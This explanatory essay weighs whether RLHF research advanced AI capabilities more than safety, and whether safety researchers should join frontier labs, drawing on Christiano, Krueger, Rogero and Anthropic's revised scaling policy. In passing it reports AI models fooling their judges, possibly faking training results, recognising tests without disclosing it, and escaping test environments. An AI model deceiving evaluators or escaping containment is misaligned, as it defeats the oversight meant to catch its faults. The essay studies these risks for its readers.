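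### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI until 2020 and was the first author of a 2017 paper that introduced much of the method. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in early 2023, he defends that work against the charge that it did more harm than good.

He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge a model's actions and train it on those judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this impractical because human judgements cost too much. Nobody could study the deeper problems, such as models fooling their judges, until someone had made the basic version work. More ambitious proposals use the same parts. In one, debate, AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

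Christiano also argues that safety researchers are a small share of the people advancing AI and aren't trying to speed it up. He says other training methods worked nearly as well as RLHF, and companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. He guesses that his own work from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent, which might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In his view, holding RLHF back would also have left people underestimating what models could do, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they found out.

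He also answers the complaint about false security. RLHF can hide bad behaviour without fixing it, but researchers can still train models without RLHF and study them. If nobody had developed it, companies would have hidden the same faults with cruder methods. He thinks it is far too optimistic to expect visible faults to force anyone to look for a deeper solution. This is a good reply where researchers are concerned, but a weaker one to Krueger's worry about the public, who see only the models after RLHF.

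Christiano concedes that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and that researchers should have to show that their work addresses an important failure. Krueger could agree with both points. They disagree about how much the work on RLHF sped up AI development and what benefits it brought.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic thought ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that RLHF was mostly responsible. Christiano replied that the free chat window mattered more, and that ordinary training on good examples of dialogue would have had a similar effect. After agreeing on how to count investment, they found that they disagreed less than it had first seemed. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to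 16 weeks.

There was little evidence of how much RLHF had contributed to the improvement. Other comments in the same thread explain that OpenAI trained one 2022 model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Some users saw a big improvement in text-davinci-002 and a smaller one in text-davinci-003, which supports Christiano's view. But both models were built on a newer base model than GPT-3, so part of the improvement came from the base model rather than from either kind of training. The critic cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of the result without RLHF, but relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

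Christiano also weakened his case by admitting that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. The objection he found most compelling was that researchers could have worked on something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF. If others would have developed it anyway, as he argued, then his work did less good as well as less harm. In the post on scalable oversight, Krueger had urged extreme caution with such arguments, because one person's refusal can sometimes change what a whole field considers acceptable.

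Most specialists seem unwilling to give up research over its side effects. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them, including Krueger, from 2023 and early 2024. When asked whether the research they favoured could speed up capabilities, they commonly objected that all useful safety research can. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, thought work was harmful if it added "raw horsepower" without understanding or control, but worth doing if it greatly improved both, even if it accelerated progress. Krueger was interested in research that shows policymakers why they need to act.

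### Weighing risk against time

Suppose, for illustration, that an alignment method cuts the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to 15 per cent but makes AI so much more profitable that a dangerous system arrives a year earlier. The method then reduces the overall risk only if losing that year of preparation adds less than five percentage points. If it adds six, the total is 21 per cent and the method does harm.

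The length of the speed-up matters as much. This table shows the same method's total risk for speed-ups at the upper end of each ChatGPT estimate and for the full year.

| System arrives early by | If a lost year adds 3 points | If a lost year adds 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| 16 weeks | 15.9% | 16.8% |
| 1 year | 18% | 21% |

If the method removes five percentage points of risk, it is clearly worth a speed-up of weeks. Someone who thinks RLHF will fail on superintelligence would put the benefit near zero and so count even a four-week speed-up as a net loss.

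The benefit depends on whether alignment training still works in situations unlike those in the training. Anthropic has some encouraging evidence that it can. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell almost to zero in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves, a quite different task from giving advice. When the researchers instead trained on cases resembling the test, the test score improved but the results of separate audits did not. So some alignment training does more than teach a model to pass a test, and teaching the reasons behind good behaviour may carry over better to new situations than giving examples of it. But the models were far short of superintelligence, and the experiments cannot show whether the effect would hold in a system that understood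 its training well enough to fake the results.

The value of a lost year is harder to estimate. Researchers could test the safety methods available at the end of each year on the same later, more capable models. If each year's methods did much better than the last, a year of preparation would be worth a lot. If only methods developed on the latest models worked, the early years would have been worth little. Christiano expects the early years to be worth little because he thinks most effective safety work will happen when systems are close to being dangerous. This test would not measure what governments do with the time. Krueger thinks the technical problems could take decades, so for him a year is worth roughly as much as the political progress people can make in it.

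## Whether safety researchers should work at the companies

Krueger is not on record as stating a general rule against safety researchers joining the companies, and he was once an intern at DeepMind. His recorded views are narrower and mostly concern what research can achieve, whoever funds it. Still, someone who agrees with him that the companies are reckless, and that alignment research often just improves their products, would seem to have good reason to refuse a job at one.

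### What Krueger has said about company jobs

In the December talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) gave two reasons why safety is not purely a technical problem. First, safety is expensive. Keeping a human involved in an AI system's decisions, for example, will become very hard and costly. Second, safety is a common good. A company that makes its system less likely to cause extinction pays the whole cost, while everyone on Earth shares the benefit, so companies have too little incentive to invest in safety.

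In an interview during his Cambridge years, Krueger said that most of the risk comes from how companies develop and deploy AI, and that no amount of research would remove the trade-off between safety and performance. He doubted that anyone could solve alignment well enough to ensure existential safety. He therefore thought people would need to be able to agree not to build or deploy certain systems, and that such an agreement would need wide support in academia and beyond.

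None of this rules out working at a company. If the danger lies in deployment decisions, someone who takes part in them might do more good than someone who publishes papers from a university. Krueger's reason for doubting this is probably competition. In a forum comment, Krueger wrote that the AI safety community had made predictable mistakes by ignoring structural causes of risk, such as being "overly optimistic about companies prioritizing safety over competitiveness". Krueger was criticizing a forecast, and someone could join a company without sharing that optimism.

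The programme notes for Krueger's For Humanity interview list "Why research alone won't save us" as a topic. That claim applies to university research, including his own, as much as to research at OpenAI. He also gave up a job at the UK government's institute partly because he could not speak publicly in it, but he hasn't turned that experience into advice about companies.

### The promise Anthropic rewrote

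In a 2026 exchange with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, Krueger came closest to challenging one person's decision to stay at a company. Hatfield-Dodds had published some of the reasons he would quit, which he had written down before joining or as issues came up. He would leave if he came to think Anthropic was bad for the world on balance, or if he lost trust in its leaders' integrity. He would also leave if the company abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint a majority of the board, without a good replacement. He would not count his pay or his pledged donations as reasons to stay or keep quiet.

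The list also included a severe or wilful violation of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), "or misleading the public about it". The RSP is a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk as the company's models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or release models that crossed certain danger thresholds until it had safeguards to match.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, made that commitment conditional. Anthropic still commits to pause when it is in the lead. Otherwise it may proceed, with the approval of the board and the trust, on the ground that its model adds little to the danger other developers already create. It also committed to publish reports on risk and show them to outside reviewers. Anthropic explained that it had written the old policy hoping governments and competitors would follow. Because they mostly had not, it said,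 a careful company that stopped alone might only let others take the lead.

A commenter other than Krueger opened the argument by asking why Anthropic's policy change was not a wilful violation, and could not see what would count as one if this did not. Anthropic had followed a procedure it had set out beforehand for changing the policy, but the commenter doubted that this mattered much if the company was always likely to change the policy once it became too burdensome.

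Hatfield-Dodds replied that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". He gave examples of real violations:

- going ahead on the "adds little danger" ground without the approval of the board and the trust
- breaking the commitments that apply when Anthropic is in the lead
- knowingly putting misleading content in a risk report
- hiding too much of a report from its outside reviewers
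- retaliating against someone who reports a breach

He also denied that cost was the reason for the change. He objected to the previous version because he thought following it would not lead to good outcomes, since governments had done less than he had hoped in 2023 and 2024 and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments. He thought version 3.0 responded better to that situation. He added that a bad update might still make him leave, because it could convince him that Anthropic was harmful or that its leaders lacked integrity.

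Krueger then joined in, guessing that most people had read Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or at least the part about not releasing dangerous systems, as "we won't do this" rather than "we won't do this… unless we publicly change our mind first". He admitted that good data on this would be hard to get, but said there had been substantial confusion even among people who work on AI safety, and that Anthropic could easily have cleared most of it up. In his view, leaving a significant part of the public with a false belief counts as misleading the public.

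Krueger said that Hatfield-Dodds had three options if he broadly agreed with this. He could accept that his condition for quitting had been met. He could argue that the public had clearly understood that Anthropic might withdraw the commitment. Or he could deny that making such a commitment implies a commitment to keep honouring it.

The third option is the most promising for Hatfield-Dodds. Organisations often amend their policies, and publishing a procedure for amendment gives fair warning that they may. It would also be odd to require a company to keep following a safety policy that it has concluded makes people less safe. But the procedure doesn't refute the charge of misleading people, since few members of the public read the rules for amending a corporate policy. Krueger's argument here depends on equating failure to correct a misunderstanding with causing one. That seems fair if Anthropic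 knew about the misunderstanding and benefited from it. An earlier participant in the discussion had accused the company of this, though without calling it a severe violation.

Hatfield-Dodds had already written that he would read concrete suggestions for improving the RSP and argue internally for those he agreed with, but that more public debate was unlikely to be a good use of his time. The exchange still exposes a weakness in his list. If an employee promises to leave when the company breaks its policy, the company can change what would make them leave by rewriting the policy. It could not do this if the employee instead promised to leave over a specific act, such as releasing a model above a stated level of danger without stated safeguards.

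### The case for refusing

Joe Rogero, who writes about AI risk, made a much more general argument in 2025 when answering software engineers who had asked whether to work at a frontier lab. Rogero argued that these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable and brings superhuman machines closer. In Rogero's view, some emphasise alignment more than others, but none is on track to solve the hard problems. Rogero also argued that without an extremely reliable method of alignment, advancing the frontier brings extinction closer, so helping with that research is, as a very strong default, likely to be "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make".

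Many applicants answer that they would do only safety research and refuse capabilities work. Rogero calls such plans noble but thinks they badly misjudge the companies' priorities and incentives. If safety work often speeds up products, as the previous criticism holds, such a refusal would be even harder to carry out.

One reader replied that whoever builds a very powerful AI will have to align it, and will need people who know how. If no company is on track to do this, that might be a reason to join one. The reader agreed that OpenAI looked like a lost cause but thought Anthropic was at least trying. This is a good reply if more researchers would make alignment succeed in time, but if the problem needs decades, as Krueger thinks it may, adding staff to a company that intends to finish in a few years will not be enough.

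### The case for joining

The careers charity 80,000 Hours suggests working at frontier companies in several of its career reviews, because a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens there. It claims that some roles at these companies may be among the best available for reducing the risk, which leaves open whether most of the others do harm. It does not claim that the companies are good for the world.

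Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took such a role in late 2025, when he moved to Anthropic to help shape the character of its Claude models. At the time, he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and believed that no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also recognised that working there might bias his judgement and make it harder to speak freely. Carlsmith shares much of Krueger's and Rogero's pessimism, but unlike Rogero, he judges the job by what the person in it would change rather than by what the company does as a whole.

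A made-up example shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose a company adds two percentage points to the risk of extinction. A researcher who joins it lowers the risk by 0.01 points through safety work and raises it by 0.004 points by making the company faster and more trusted. The researcher reduces the risk by 0.006 points on net, even though the company is still very harmful.

But if this researcher turned the job down, somebody else would take it. Suppose the substitute would lower the risk by 0.008 points with the same side effects, for a net reduction of 0.004 points. The first researcher would then lower the risk by only 0.002 points more than the substitute. If the first researcher could lower it by 0.003 points at a university or a campaign group, they should work there instead. This calculation ignores what the substitute would have done otherwise.

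Nobody can measure these quantities, and small changes in them reverse the answer. It therefore isn't enough for Rogero to prove that a company is harmful, or for 80,000 Hours to prove that it employs people who do useful work.

### Influence and credibility

No one has measured how much staff can change what a company does. Hatfield-Dodds has argued that Anthropic's structure gives safety concerns real influence over its decisions. The trust appoints most of the board and receives reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release, and the company consults it on changes to the RSP. Critics in the same discussion accepted that the trust has strong formal powers but doubted that it uses them independently of Anthropic's leaders. Version 3.0 is compatible with either view, since the trust could have let the change through because it agreed or because it never resists.

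Persuading people inside a company also does not necessarily change its course. In early 2026 Krueger recalled that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, had called him crazy at a 2016 conference for worrying about extinction. Zaremba answered that AI was becoming very advanced and that existential risks "have to be taken seriously". OpenAI has continued to build more powerful systems.

Staff may have more influence when they act together. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, about 1,337 people signed the petition asking the US government to help control the pace of AI, including senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A government would struggle to dismiss as uninformed so many of the people who build the technology, and they could not have signed as employees if they had all followed Rogero's advice. But they appealed to the government because they did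 not think their own employers could slow down alone.

Safety researchers who work at the companies may also make them look more trustworthy. When researchers left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic, much of the AI safety community backed them and encouraged engineers to apply. Critics say this support continued as Anthropic moved towards selling its models to large companies and the military. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic, which presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety, had largely avoided the public rebukes that departing researchers aimed at OpenAI. Such a reputation helps a company recruit and deal with governments. How much an employee adds to it probably depends on what they say in public, because a researcher who keeps warning that the company might fail gives people little false comfort.

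### Access to the best models

Some research needs access that outsiders lack. Anthropic's staff had to examine Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity to find signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. Anyone who wants to shape Claude's character, as Carlsmith does, also has to work with the company that trains Claude.

Much other research can use models that anyone can download and inspect, and Krueger has continued his technical work from a university. If open versions of dangerous systems appear within roughly a year, as he expects, outsiders would have to wait about that long to study them. The delay would be a serious problem for someone trying to catch a fault before release, though it would matter little to someone looking for a general theory of how training shapes a model's goals.

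This argument for joining would be weaker if companies adopted Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Researchers could then examine the newest models without relying on the company for a salary, though they would still need its permission.

### Speaking out

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". PBS reported his warning alongside that summer's escapes from test environments, after which both companies paused some evaluations to add monitoring.

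People viewed the post more than 150 million times within two days (Fortune, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to a separate Fortune report (2026). Few outside critics have reached so many people, and Coxon's years at the companies surely helped. But he spent those years making models more capable, so his case is weak evidence about whether safety staff achieve anything by staying. Joining a company in order to resign later would also be a poor plan, since most resignations attract far less notice.

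Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this within a decade above 10 per cent. Anthropic employees can evidently say in public that the technology may be lethal, but that is easier than accusing their employer of behaving irresponsibly, which was Coxon's main charge and one he made as he was leaving.

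Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs to protect some secrets, including details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But the company would have written the rules, judged the breach and chosen the penalty itself. Colleagues who didn't know exactly what they could share would tend to be cautious, and might tell an evaluator less than the rules allowed.

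That would weaken the case for joining, because outsiders rely on employees to tell them about problems that a company would rather not publish. A contract would remove much of the problem if it gave employees a clear right to discuss safety concerns with named evaluators and had someone other than the employer judge alleged breaches. An applicant can ask for these terms before signing, when refusing the job is still easy.
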